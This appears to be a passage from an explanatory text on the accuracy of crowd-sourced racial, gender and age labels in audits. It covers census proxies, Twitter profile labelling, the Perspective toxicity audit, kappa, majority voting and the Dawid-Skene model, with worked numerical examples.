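A longer list of racial categories gives more people a correct option, but it also gives workers more wrong options to choose from. Without a "Latino" box, workers must put Latino sellers in another category, and most of these errors will be invisible because none of the available labels could have been right. With the box, workers recognise perhaps four in five Latino sellers, but they also apply the label to White people with medium skin, biracial people and some light-skinned Black people.

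Proxies' answers can match self-identification less often when the racial categories don't fit how people see themselves, as happened in the 2000 and 2010 censuses. Those censuses asked about Hispanic origin and race separately, and the race question had no Hispanic option. Many Hispanic people don't identify with any of the listed races, and some choose "White" while others choose "Some Other Race". Proxies who correctly reported that a person was Hispanic then had to guess which of these the household had picked. For people whose households said Hispanic and White, 48% of proxies gave the same combination and 34% said Hispanic and "Some Other Race". Among all Hispanics, the match was 86% on origin alone but only 45% on origin and race together, although the proxies knew just as much about their neighbours in both calculations.

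Match rates also depend on the form people use to describe themselves. Match.com let daters tick several boxes, while Feliciano's students normally gave one answer. A dater who ticked "Black" and "White" could therefore get a fully matching label only if the observers chose "other" and wrote in the mixture. If the site had allowed only one box, he might have ticked "Black", and a "Black" label from the same observers would have counted as a match.

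An auditor can avoid some of this by giving sellers and workers the same list and letting both choose more than one answer. If she wants to know how clients see the sellers, she could first show clients a few dozen photographs and let them write whatever comes to mind. Judging by the sorting experiment, they would write "Latino" often and "multiracial" rarely. Including a category that clients would never think of could produce labels that don't describe anyone's first impression.

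### Brazil and other countries

Observers' labels match self-identification as well as they do in the United States because observers and the people they label learned the same racial categories. In other countries, both groups may share a different set of categories that a form using American ones doesn't include.

Brazil's census asks for a person's "colour or race" and offers *branca* (white), *parda* (brown), *preta* (black), *amarela* (yellow, meaning of East Asian descent) and *indígena*. *Parda*, the most common answer in 2022, covers people of many mixtures and complexions and has no equivalent among FairFace's seven categories. A worker using those categories might label a *parda* seller from Salvador Black, Latino, Middle Eastern or White. "Latino" wouldn't distinguish sellers on a Brazilian site, since it would apply to nearly all of them.

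The auditor can't fix this afterwards by mapping one set of categories onto the other. Brazilian law counts *preta* and *parda* people as the Black population, so she might treat everyone in those two groups as Black. But US-based workers would probably reserve "Black" for the darker-skinned among them, as Feliciano's students did, and label many of the others Latino or White. Compared with the sellers' own answers, her labels would have low sensitivity for Black Brazilians, and most of the people they missed would have lighter skin.

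Hiring Brazilian workers and using the Brazilian list would remove the mismatch between systems, but not all of the error. Feliciano contrasts a 1970 study, which found observers in Brazil unsure how to classify people, with a later one in Puerto Rico, where observers largely agreed. Brazilian and American observers also classify mixed-race faces differently and rely on different features. An accuracy figure from students in Southern California therefore can't be applied to Brazil, even for the same photographs.

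Migrants may move between systems of racial classification. Feliciano cites interviews with Puerto Rican and Dominican migrants, many of whom gave their race as Hispanic although Americans would class them as White or Black on sight. On a site with sellers from several countries, two sellers who look alike may have grown up using different racial terms for themselves, but a worker who sees only their faces has to give them the same label.

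## Labelling social media users from their profiles

In the experiments on age, gender and race, nearly every photograph showed one face, and the researchers knew whose it was. The daters in Feliciano's study had posted photographs of themselves to attract a partner. People on Twitter (now X) have less reason to show themselves, so labelling their profiles is a different task from labelling portraits.

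### What the profile picture shows

Many profile pictures don't show the user. Golder, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, cite a study in which software found a single face in the pictures of only 30.8% of users. A manual check suggested that 80% of these faces could belong to the account holder rather than, for example, a celebrity. By these figures, about a quarter of accounts show one face that may be the user's. The share that actually show the user is lower if some of those faces belonged to other people the checkers didn't recognise.

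Workers can't judge a user's race, gender or age from a picture of a landscape or a pet, but they can say so if the form has an "unsure" option. A picture of a celebrity is worse because workers may agree on a label that is wrong for the user. If a fan uses a portrait of Beyoncé, three workers will probably agree that the account belongs to a Black woman, whoever the fan is. With a photograph of a couple, workers may all pick the man without knowing whose account it is. Yildiz, Munson and colleagues (2017), in *Using Twitter data for demographic research*, suspect that some parents use pictures of their children, because software that analyses faces found a larger share of users under 20 than human workers did, especially among girls.

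Even a real picture of the user can mislead. If a 45-year-old uses a photograph taken ten years ago, workers see a 35-year-old. Filters that smooth skin remove wrinkles, which help observers judge age. A user can also generate a face of any age or race with AI. None of these studies counted old, edited or generated pictures, and workers often have no way to spot them.

*Organizations are Users Too* (McCorriston, Jurgens and Ruths, 2015) estimates that organisations run 9.4% of active Twitter accounts with English-language profiles. The researchers showed Mechanical Turk workers each account's name, description, picture and six recent tweets, and kept the 20,273 accounts on which three workers agreed. After the researchers rejected about a third of the responses for failing test questions, all three workers agreed on 90.7% of accounts, with a kappa of 0.95. An auditor can therefore screen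 out organisations easily, but her form has to include them as an option. If it offers only "man" and "woman", workers will have to assign a gender to organisations.

### How well workers label whole profiles

Yildiz and colleagues tested crowd workers on ordinary profiles. Through CrowdFlower, they paid workers two cents for every five Twitter users they labelled, all from South East England. Workers saw parts of each profile and chose a sex and one of six age bands, or answered that the account was not a person or that they couldn't tell. The researchers then checked the answers for 250 randomly chosen users against the sex and age they had found by searching LinkedIn profiles, electoral rolls, personal websites and the Twitter profiles themselves.

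The workers got the sex right for 86.4% of the 250 accounts, and for 93.9% of the 114 that had a valid image. Both figures are below the 99% that observers reached with clear photographs of cisgender adults. Age was much harder:

| Age according to the researchers | Users | Workers' labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 to 29 | 63 | 80 | 46 |
| 30 to 39 | 66 | 59 | 33 |
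| 40 to 49 | 27 | 17 | 9 |
| 50 to 59 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| 60 and over | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Not a person, or unknown | 69 | 77 | 58 |

Workers matched the researchers on 152 of the 250 accounts, the 60.8% overall accuracy that Yildiz and colleagues report. But 58 of those matches were accounts without an owner of known age. Among the 181 users whose age the researchers had found, workers chose the right band for 94, or 52%. They also labelled only 26 users as 40 or over, when there were 44, so an audit of how Twitter treats older users would have included far too few of them if it had relied on these labels.

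The check may overstate the workers' accuracy, because the researchers used profile pictures as one of their own sources. If a picture was 15 years out of date, the workers and the researchers could have made the same mistake. On the other hand, workers who read English well might have done better, because the task included reading English text. About 85% of the workers who gave a country of origin came from countries where less than half the population speaks English.

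### How researchers label Twitter users by race

Researchers have seldom checked racial labels this carefully. Golder and colleagues searched 17 databases for work published up to May 2021 and found 67 studies that inferred Twitter users' race or ethnicity, mostly for users in the United States. Twelve of the studies used human labellers and the other 55 used software. The manual studies covered between 392 and 4,900 users, while the largest automated one covered 168 million.

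In most of the manual studies, the researchers or their assistants apparently did the labelling themselves. Some looked for statements such as "Black American" in a user's tweets or description, and others judged race from the profile picture. Only two of the 12 used Mechanical Turk. One of these, *Using Twitter for Demographic and Social Science Research* (McCormick, Lee and colleagues, 2017), studied people who had tweeted that they would not vote in the 2012 US presidential election. Workers coded demographic details from the users' photographs, which text-searching programs can't read, and the researchers evaluated the coding's reliability. Reliability normally means agreement between coders, not accuracy.

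Fourteen of the automated studies matched names or locations against census data, 24 built their own classifiers and 17 used ready-made software. An inference from a surname or neighbourhood may hold for the people who share it as a group but be wrong about a particular user. One name-based program that Golder and colleagues describe correctly labelled 94% of White users and 33% of Black users.

Golder and colleagues found that 45 of the 67 studies reported some measure of performance, but few of them compared their labels with an appropriate reference. Several reported the software's confidence scores. *Who Makes Trends?*, a 2017 audit by Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues of the users behind Twitter's trending topics, also compared the software's racial labels with labels that people had given to 100 of the pictures. The two matched for 79% of the pictures, which measures only agreement.

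In the studies that reported accuracy, it ranged from 45% to 93% and was significantly lower for people of colour. Auditors can't use this range to choose a method, because some studies only separated Black users from everyone else while others used four or more categories. The range also doesn't show differences between groups. In one manual study, coders were right about 90% of Black and White users, but only 45% to 60% of Hispanic and Asian users. Golder and colleagues attribute the high figure for Black users to the fact that they were more likely to state their race. If so, the coders were partly copying what users had written, and would do worse with Black users who didn't state their race.

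Newer studies still use human observers' judgments as the correct answer. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested AI models that read both text and pictures on 263 users of X. Four trained annotators supplied the "ground truth", judging race mainly from selfies and using phrases such as "Black engineer" or "Latina mom" as support. The resulting labels mix perceived race with self-identified race, so a model's score against them doesn't measure how well it predicts either one.

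Workers can label public figures more easily because they can look them up. In *Race- and gender-based under-representation of creative contributors*, Topaz, Higdon and colleagues (2022) had at least four Mechanical Turk workers research each of about 4,900 artists, designers, film-makers and musicians, using Wikipedia, Google or any other source. One of the researchers then labelled 142 of these people without seeing the workers' answers and agreed with the consensus every time. Topaz and colleagues call this robustness rather than accuracy, since it compares one observer with others. Most Twitter users have no Wikipedia page, so the method wouldn't work nearly as well for them.

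### Checking labels against users' own answers

Researchers could test crowd labels of whole profiles directly by asking people in a survey for their race, gender, age and Twitter name, then showing their profiles to workers who don't know the answers. None of the studies above did this. Golder and colleagues recommend collecting Twitter names in surveys, as the British Social Attitudes Survey did in 2015.

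This test would still miss many users. *Sociodemographics and Transdiagnostic Mental Health Symptoms in SOCIAL*, a study of mental health and language, asked 1,123 people for their Twitter names. Only 580 gave a valid one, and they differed demographically from the rest. Workers' accuracy on those 580 profiles might not hold for people unwilling to link their account to a survey.

*Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts* (Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, 2015) came close to a direct test, but showed workers only tweets. Nine US-based workers read 20 tweets by each user and guessed either gender or age. The researchers knew the gender of 1,000 users from other public profiles those users had linked to, and the age of another 1,000 from tweets wishing them a happy birthday.

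Female workers guessed users' gender correctly 75% of the time and male workers 73%, compared with 50% by chance. Both groups did far worse than people who see a clear face. Age was harder to guess. With five age bands to choose from, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and workers did no better than that for users aged 31 to 40. The workers most confident about age, those aged 18 to 22 and those over 40, were also the least accurate, so an auditor who gives extra weight to confident workers could make the age labels worse.

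### One hundred accounts in three versions

An auditor who asks workers to label Twitter users has to decide whether to show them the profile's text, its pictures or both. In *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, Jiang and Vosoughi (2020) tested whether this choice affects the labels. They made three versions of 100 Twitter profiles: the full profile without the exact username, only the display name and description, and only the profile picture and cover photo. Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each version of each profile, which gave 500 sets of answers for each type of version.

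Jiang and Vosoughi didn't know the users' true demographics, so they measured agreement. For each account they calculated the entropy of the five answers, which is zero if all the workers agree and rises as they split. With two possible answers, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a three-to-two split has 0.97. They then tested whether the average entropy differed between versions. The table gives p-values, the probability of a difference at least that large if the version had no effect on agreement:

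| Versions compared | Age | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile and images | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Full profile and text | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Text and images | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Workers agreed about gender to about the same degree whether they saw the full profile or only the images, but their agreement differed when they saw only text. Jiang and Vosoughi infer that workers who see both rely mostly on the picture.

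That is plausible, but entropy can't establish it. Suppose a user's description leads all five workers to answer "man", and her photograph leads another five to answer "woman". The entropy is zero both times, so the test finds no difference, although every label has changed. For the same reason, the high p-values for race don't show that workers gave the same racial labels to the text as to the pictures. Jiang and Vosoughi had also reduced race to "White" and "Non White" for this experiment, so if one worker thought a user was Black and another thought he was Latino, they counted as agreeing.

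The gender result is fairly weak. The lowest p-value among the nine comparisons is 0.01, and a strict correction for multiple testing would require one below about 0.006. Jiang and Vosoughi say their results are not definitive. The experiment gives auditors a reason to test their own forms on several versions of a profile, but it can't show which version produces the most accurate labels.

### An audit of the Perspective toxicity tool

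Jiang and Vosoughi then used crowd labels to audit Perspective, a free tool from Jigsaw and Google that scores how toxic a comment is. News publishers including The New York Times have used it. The researchers wanted to know whether Perspective scores tweets differently depending on who wrote them.

They gathered the usernames and descriptions of 3,000 active Twitter users and asked three Mechanical Turk workers to label each user's age, gender and race, this time with White, Black, Asian and Latinx as the racial options. They had planned to keep only the users on whom all three workers agreed, but there were so few that one unusual account could have distorted a group's result, so they accepted two matching answers out of three. They then collected up to 3,200 recent tweets from each user, removed retweets and anything not in English, and ran the rest through Perspective.

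The scores differed significantly between every pair of racial groups and most pairs of age groups, but not between men and women. Profanity seemed to explain much of these differences. A tweet that swore in surprise at a spider web scored 0.91 out of 1, while one that called immigrants invaders scored 0.47. Tweets with features of African American English also tended to score higher.

Nobody asked the 3,000 users about themselves, so the racial result describes users whom at least two workers labelled Black, White, Asian or Latinx. Whether it also holds for people who identify with those groups depends on which users the workers mislabelled. The researchers mention only usernames and descriptions, so the workers may not have seen any photographs. A worker may label a user Black because the description contains African American slang, and that user probably also uses slang in tweets, where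 it raises the Perspective score. Workers would more often put Black users who write in standard English in another group. The audit would then find a larger gap between the labelled groups than exists between Black users and others.

The p-values are probably also too small. Jiang and Vosoughi compared collections of tweets, and a single user could contribute thousands of them. Because one person's tweets resemble each other, we learn much less about a group from 3,000 tweets by one user than from one tweet each by 3,000 users. However, they also compared tweets within a single demographic group and found no significant difference, which is somewhat reassuring.

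Other parts of the audit don't depend on the labels. The spider-web tweet is harmless, whoever wrote it. Jiang and Vosoughi also cite research that compared dialects instead of people and found that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as offensive. That result supports their concern about Perspective without anyone having to guess a user's race.

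Nobody will be able to repeat the audit with better labels once Perspective shuts down. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, that will happen after December 31, 2026, and the company accepted new requests for access only until February 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues discuss what researchers who used the tool for measurement can learn from its closure.

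### The users who drop out

Auditors usually drop the users whom nobody could label, so their results describe only the users who remain, who can be a minority of the original sample. Vikatos, Messias and colleagues (2017), in *Linguistic Diversities of Demographic Groups in Twitter*, began with about 6.3 million US users and discarded 68.68% of them before analysing any faces, partly because the link to a user's picture stops working when the user changes it. They also removed everyone whose picture showed no recognisable face or more than one. *Characterizing Interconnections and Linguistic Patterns in Twitter* (2018), a dissertation that started from the same number of pictures, produced demographic labels for 1.6 million users, about a quarter of the total.

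Losing three quarters of the users at random would do little harm to a sample that size. But people don't choose their pictures at random. On the freelance site, some Black sellers might use a logo because they expect clients to avoid them if they show their faces. Suppose the workers label every visible face correctly, and sellers with logos escape any discrimination. With invented numbers:

| Sellers | Number | On the first page | Rate |
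|---|---|---|---|
| Black, face visible | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Black, logo | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Not Black, face visible | 720 | 216 | 30% |
| Not Black, logo | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The auditor can label only the sellers whose faces are visible, and among them she finds a gap of 10 percentage points. Among all sellers, 24% of Black sellers and 30% of the others reach the first page, a gap of 6 points. Her figure is correct for sellers who show their faces but too high for Black sellers as a whole. If the sellers with logos were doing worse than the rest, her figure could be too low. Hiring more workers wouldn't help, because her labels are already correct.

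Dropping users when the workers disagree about them causes a similar problem. Feliciano's observers disagreed far more often about daters who identified as Black and White than about those who identified only as Black. An audit that keeps only the users workers agree on would therefore drop a much larger share of multiracial users than of others.

Missing ages can also skew a sample. In the 2025 study of AI models, annotators took ages from explicit statements such as "turning 25 today" or from birthday posts, and left out users whose age they couldn't establish. Most of the remaining users were fairly young. The researchers say this reflects who uses X, but young people may also be more likely to post about their birthdays.

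### Users who describe themselves

Some users state their race in their profile, so the auditor does not have to guess it. *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues, 2020) searched eight years of tweets and found 2.67 million users whose profile descriptions contained one of ten words, such as "black", "asian" or "latina". Many of these users were not stating their own race, since "black" and "white" are also colours and a user may write about black sheep or white people in general.

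Wood-Doughty and colleagues scored each description by how close the racial word stood to words people use about themselves, so "Black farmer" scores higher than "Black beans farmer". They also removed descriptions that listed other colours, put the racial word in quotation marks, followed it with a plural noun or contained any of a list of common phrases. The share of the remaining descriptions that were true self-descriptions rose from 76.7% to 86.8%.

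A stricter search for phrases such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy" produced 112,000 users whose profiles were still available, of whom 1.4% were Hispanic or Latino. The figure was 6.1% among Twitter users who gave their race in a survey for *User-Level Race and Ethnicity Predictors from Twitter Text* (Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar, 2018). Part of the shortfall may be because Wood-Doughty and colleagues left countries of origin out of their search words, so they would have missed a user who called herself Colombian but never used the word "Latina".

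They then used the survey to compare crowd labels with self-descriptions indirectly. They trained the same kind of program on each, had it predict race from the words in users' recent tweets, and checked its predictions against the survey answers. These are the percentages it got right:

| Training labels | White | Black | Hispanic or Latino | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 95.1 | 49.8 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
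| Self-descriptions, equal groups | 41.1 | 77.1 | 16.7 | 51.3 |

The program trained on crowd labels had a higher overall accuracy than the one trained on self-descriptions, 83% against 43%, but only because 81% of the people in the survey were White. It almost never classified a Latino user as Latino. This doesn't prove that the crowd workers mislabelled Latino users, because the training sets also differed in size and balance. The crowd-labelled set covered only about 3,500 users, few of them Latino or Asian, while the self-described set had 31,000, divided equally among the four groups.

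Self-descriptions are the better reference for how users identify, but few users provide them. Golder and colleagues cite a search of 14 million users in which only about 0.1% matched precise patterns for stating a race or ethnicity. Users who state their race may also write differently from those who don't. A Black woman who mentions her race in her profile, for example, probably mentions it in her tweets more often than other Black women do. An early version of Perspective scored "I am a black woman" 0.85 for toxicity and "I am a man" 0.20. An auditor who tested that version only on women who mention their race in their profiles would have overestimated how toxic it rated Black women's tweets in general, even if every racial label was correct.

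## Agreement between annotators and the limits of majority voting

Researchers who have nothing to check crowd labels against usually report how often the workers agreed and keep the majority's answer, assuming that several workers will seldom make the same mistake. This is the third premise, that combining several annotators removes most of the error. It holds for mistakes that workers make separately, such as misclicks, but not for mistakes that come from the picture, because every worker sees the same picture.

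### Calculating kappa

Suppose two workers label the same 1,000 sellers on the freelance site, and each calls 250 of them Black. They give the same label to 900 sellers, so their agreement is 90%. But they would often have agreed even if they had handed out their labels at random. Both would have said "Black" for 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25% of sellers, and "not Black" for 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, which makes 62.5% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the largest amount above chance that was possible:

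kappa = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73

Kappa depends on the racial mix of sellers as well as on the workers. If two workers each label 90% of Black sellers and 90% of other sellers correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of sellers whatever the mix. But the workers' kappa will be 0.64 if half the sellers are Black and 0.25 if only 5% are. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), warn that accurate annotators can get a low kappa for this reason.

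A high kappa doesn't mean the labels are accurate either. In Passonneau and Carpenter's extreme example, two annotators choose between two answers and are always wrong, yet their kappa is a perfect 1.

### Race in 1,919 orthodontic records

Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues (2011), in *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, studied the records of 1,919 orthodontic patients from Albuquerque, New Mexico. Eight students and staff from a university anthropology department judged the patients' race, with at least two observers for each patient. Observers could choose as many categories as they liked. For 1,521 patients, both observers chose exactly one, and these are the kappas for that group:

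| Category | Kappa |
|---|---|
| African American | 0.98 |
| European American | 0.92 |
| Asian American | 0.89 |
| Hispanic American | 0.87 |
| Native American | 0.85 |

Even the lowest of these figures would look excellent in an audit report, but when at least one observer called a patient Native American, both did so only 75% of the time. In another 21% of these cases, the other observer chose Hispanic American. The table also leaves out the patients who were harder to classify, those for whom at least one observer chose more than one race. Agreement on them was only 66%.

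The observers saw each patient's name and address, photographs from the front and side, and pictures of the teeth. The name was the clue they most often agreed was useful, especially for Asian and Hispanic patients, and an address such as Zuni Pueblo could reveal a patient's tribe. Crowd workers who see only a profile picture would probably agree less often about these groups.

The number of correct labels is unknown because the records contained neither the patients' own answers nor the orthodontist's. Edgar and colleagues mention that Filipinos may have Spanish surnames and identify as Asian. Two observers who relied on such a surname would both wrongly answer "Hispanic American", which would raise kappa.

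Observers who read the same file also have fewer reasons to disagree than people with different information. In a comparison cited by Edgar and colleagues, two separate sources of race data at the Veterans Administration agreed on only 23% of Native Americans. The patients were different, so the gap between 23% and 75% could have other causes, but some of it probably comes from the shared file.

### When voting removes errors

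The mathematical case for majority voting comes from the theory of juries. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes its theorems as the technical core of arguments for the "wisdom of crowds". Under Condorcet's classic theorem, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters' errors are independent. For crowd labels, independence means that if one worker mislabels a seller, the next worker is no more likely than usual to mislabel that seller too.

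Suppose each worker is right 80% of the time about whether a seller is Black. With three independent workers, the chance that all three are right is 0.8³, or 51.2%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. The second column of this table continues the calculation for larger groups, and the other two show what happens when the errors aren't independent:

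| Workers | Independent errors | All misread the same fifth | Some sellers harder than others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 82% |
| 7 | 97% | 80% | 82% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 79% |

If every worker misjudges the same fifth of sellers, the majority vote will be wrong about those sellers too, so paying for 25 workers gives an auditor no more accuracy than paying for one.

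The last column is probably closer to real photographs. It assumes that workers are 95% accurate on 70% of the sellers but only 45% accurate on the other 30%, which still averages 80%. Voting soon removes nearly all the errors on the easy sellers. On the hard ones, the wrong answer is slightly more popular, so adding voters makes it more likely to win. With an enormous crowd, overall accuracy would fall to 70%, below a single worker's 80%. Although the workers never copy one another, their errors are related because some faces mislead most people.

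Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove that as a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is typically below 100%. Jurors all judge the crime from the same evidence, which sometimes points to the wrong person. For crowd workers the evidence is the photograph, so adding workers gives the auditor a more reliable reading of the photograph but no new information about the seller.

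Annotators share other evidence besides the face. Tufts Now's *Cues as simple as what people wear* (2011) describes an experiment on how high- or low-status clothes affect judgements of race. Even when participants decided that a face in low-status clothes was White, they first moved the mouse slightly towards "Black". In *The Effects of Stereotypical Cues on the Social Categorization*, Newton, Dickter and Gyurovski showed people a social networking profile of someone whose race was ambiguous, with details stereotypical of Black people, of White people or of neither. Participants tended to categorise the person in line with the stereotype. A seller's suit or list of hobbies could therefore influence all the workers in the same direction.

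An auditor can shuffle the photographs for each worker to make some shared errors independent, such as the pull of the preceding face on age guesses. Workers will still share the errors caused by a misleading photograph unless she finds a second photograph of the same person.

### An independence test on dating profiles

Feliciano's study of dating photographs reports how often individual observers made a mistake and how often most of the observers judging a dater made the same mistake. These two rates are enough to test whether the observers' errors were independent.

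On average, 11.26% of observers took a Latino dater for White. Feliciano required five matching answers out of seven for a consensus label. If each observer had an independent 11.26% chance of answering "White", the chance that exactly five of seven would do so is 21 × 0.1126⁵ × 0.8874², or about 0.030%, where 21 is the number of ways to pick five people from seven. Including the chances of six or seven such answers raises the total to 0.031%.

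| Wrong consensus about Latino daters | Expected if errors are independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 of 1,158 | 56 |
| Black | 0.01 of 1,158 | 36 |

The auditor should have expected the consensus label to be White for no Latino daters, or perhaps one. The actual rate was nearly 5%, about 150 times the expected rate. Neither chance nor small departures from the assumption of exactly seven valid answers can explain that difference.

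The cause is mostly the daters' skin colour. In Feliciano's statistical model, the probability of a consensus that a Latino dater is White falls almost to zero for daters with medium skin, so the observers who agreed on this mistake were mostly judging people with light skin.

Voting therefore raised the share of matching labels for Latino daters only from about 80% to 81%. If the annotators' errors had been independent, about 85% of Latino daters would have had a matching consensus, and nearly all the rest would have had no consensus. If an auditor dropped the daters without a clear label, 91% of the remaining Latino daters would have a matching one, but most of that improvement would come from excluding people.

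The share of the seven observers who answered "Latino" had a standard deviation of 0.26 across Latino daters. If the observers had been independent, it would have been about 0.15. By the usual formula, the average of their seven answers is only as stable as an average of about 2.4 independent ones.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority voting gives a careless worker the same weight as a careful one. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to estimate how often each observer errs without knowing the correct answers. They were working on errors in patient records, and researchers have since applied their method to crowd labels.

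*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos of people who look bored, confused, engaged or frustrated, used the model to combine annotators' ratings. The procedure first estimates the most likely label for each video from everyone's answers. It then compares each annotator's answers with those labels to estimate their error rates. Next, it estimates the labels again, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. The last two steps repeat until the error rates are low enough or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

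The model keeps separate error rates for each true category, so it can allow for a worker who says "Black" too readily. Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with word meanings, and the same numbers fit the freelance site. Suppose 20% of sellers are Black, and three workers label one of them:

| Worker | Says "Black" about Black sellers | Says "Black" about other sellers | Answer this time |
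|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Black |
| B | 65% | 30% | Black |
| C | 90% | 20% | Not Black |

The chance that a seller is Black and gets these three answers is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975. The chance that a seller is not Black and gets them is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability that this seller is Black is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, even though two of the three workers answered "Black". The model gives less weight to A's and B's answers because they often label sellers Black who are not, and more to C's because C seldom misses a Black seller.

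This is an advantage over voting when workers differ in skill. A worker who gives the same answer to every picture has no effect on the model's result, because that answer is equally likely whatever the truth. Passonneau and Carpenter asked 228 Mechanical Turk workers about the meanings of 45 words in sentences, and collected up to 25 answers per sentence. For 42 of the words, the model assigned a probability above 99% to at least about 80% of the labels.

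That certainty depends on the assumption that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of such methods, identifies as key. Under this assumption, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, an annotator's answer depends on the item only through its true label. Applied to race, the model assumes that every Latino seller is equally easy to recognise, whether her skin is light or medium.

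Feliciano's figures for daters who identified only as White or only as Latino show how overconfident the result can be. A Dawid-Skene model with the correct average error rates for her students would estimate that about one in 4,000 of those with a White consensus were Latino. The actual share was one in 25.

No analysis of the votes alone can detect an error that every worker makes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 sellers identify as Latino, every worker labels the same 20 of them White, and the workers make no other mistakes. The votes would be the same if the site had only 80 Latino sellers and the workers made no mistakes at all. The model's first step would label the 20 sellers White, its second would estimate that no worker had made an error, and the procedure would stop.

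Passonneau and Carpenter suggest that a more realistic model would also estimate each item's difficulty, which would widen the margins of error. That would help with faces on which the workers disagree. But if all the workers misread a face in the same way, the model would rate it as easy and still give the wrong label a high probability. The auditor needs outside information, such as the sellers' own answers, to find these errors.

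### How the choice of annotators affects the labels

Some shared errors come from the annotators' backgrounds. Annotators who grew up with the same ideas about race may agree with one another but disagree with a different group.

Harris (2002), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked 1,672 first-year college students to classify people in photographs through a web survey. The students' own race, sex and familiarity with racial groups all influenced their answers. According to Feliciano's summary, White, Asian and multiracial students were more likely than others to place a photograph in their own group, while Black students were no more likely than others to answer "Black". Women gave multiracial answers more often than men. Harris chose photographs of people whose race was ambiguous, so his results probably overstate the differences that would appear with a normal mix of profile pictures.

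Herman's study of yearbook photographs found no such observer effects. In Feliciano's study, observers did not favour their own groups, but Asian observers were slightly more likely to label daters Latino, and Black observers were less likely to label them White. As in Harris's study, the observers' race did not affect how often they answered "Black".

The largest effect in Feliciano's model is that of the observers' gender. The model predicts that an all-male group would label an otherwise average dater White with a probability of 18% and Latino with a probability of 45%. For an all-female group, the figures are 34% and 20%. These are extrapolations, because only five of the 29 students were men, and on average women made up 83% of the observers for each dater. The estimates for groups in which 60% of observers are Black are even less reliable, since only two students identified solely as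 Black. Feliciano also advises caution. The results give auditors a reason to record their workers' demographics, but auditors can't use them to correct the labels.

Edgar and colleagues reported no significant difference between their observers in how often they chose each race, with a p-value of 1.00. But the test compared each observer's average share across the five categories, which is always about 20% because the shares add up to about 100%. The test could not have found a difference, so its result is not evidence that the observers judged alike. The shares themselves varied a good deal. One observer chose European American 91% of the time and Hispanic American 5% of the time, while another chose each of them 45% of the time. This doesn't prove that the observers judged differently, since they may have seen different patients.

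*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) compared four face datasets, including FairFace, that all had categories equivalent to Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu trained a separate classifier on each dataset, so that it would learn that dataset's way of assigning race, and then had all the classifiers label the same faces. They concluded that each dataset had a substantially different racial system behind the same category names. Among people whom annotators had labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree about those with blond hair. Differences between the datasets' annotators may partly explain these results, though the datasets also contain different faces. Still, high agreement among one dataset's annotators doesn't mean that another dataset's annotators would give the same labels.

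A more varied pool would make some errors less correlated, because workers from different places would bring different assumptions, but workers would still share errors caused by the photograph itself. In an audit of how clients treat sellers, the auditor needs workers who see race as the clients do, which may mean a less varied pool.

### FairFace's rule for three workers

FairFace required at least two of three workers to give the same answer, and sent the image to three new workers if all three answers differed. For gender, the agreement requirement filters out nothing, because at least two of three workers always agree when the only choices are "male" and "female", even if all of them are guessing.

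The rule is stricter for race, which has seven options, but it still lets many doubtful faces through. Suppose workers who see a certain Latino man independently choose "Latino" 50% of the time, "White" 30% and "Middle Eastern" 20%, and the second round also needs two matching answers:

| Outcome | First round | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| White | 21.6% | 25.5% |
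| Middle Eastern | 10.4% | 12.3% |
| No two answers match | 18.0% | 3.2% |

Half of the individual answers are wrong, yet the rule would discard only about 3% of faces like his, and 39% of those it kept would have the wrong label. The second round gives workers another opportunity to agree by chance, and it ignores the first three answers, which were evidence that the face was hard to classify.

Kärkkäinen and Joo considered the labels still noisy, so they trained a program on them and rechecked the labels that differed from its predictions. This is a sensible way to find isolated mistakes. If a misclick helped to label a typical East Asian face "Black", the program would probably predict "East Asian", and the researchers would check the label again.

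The program is much less useful against errors the workers share, because it learns from their labels and so provides little independent check on them. If workers consistently labelled light-skinned Latino people White, the program would learn to do the same. Its predictions would match the labels, so nobody would recheck them. Khan and Fu rely on this tendency when they use a trained classifier to represent the habits of the people who labelled a dataset.

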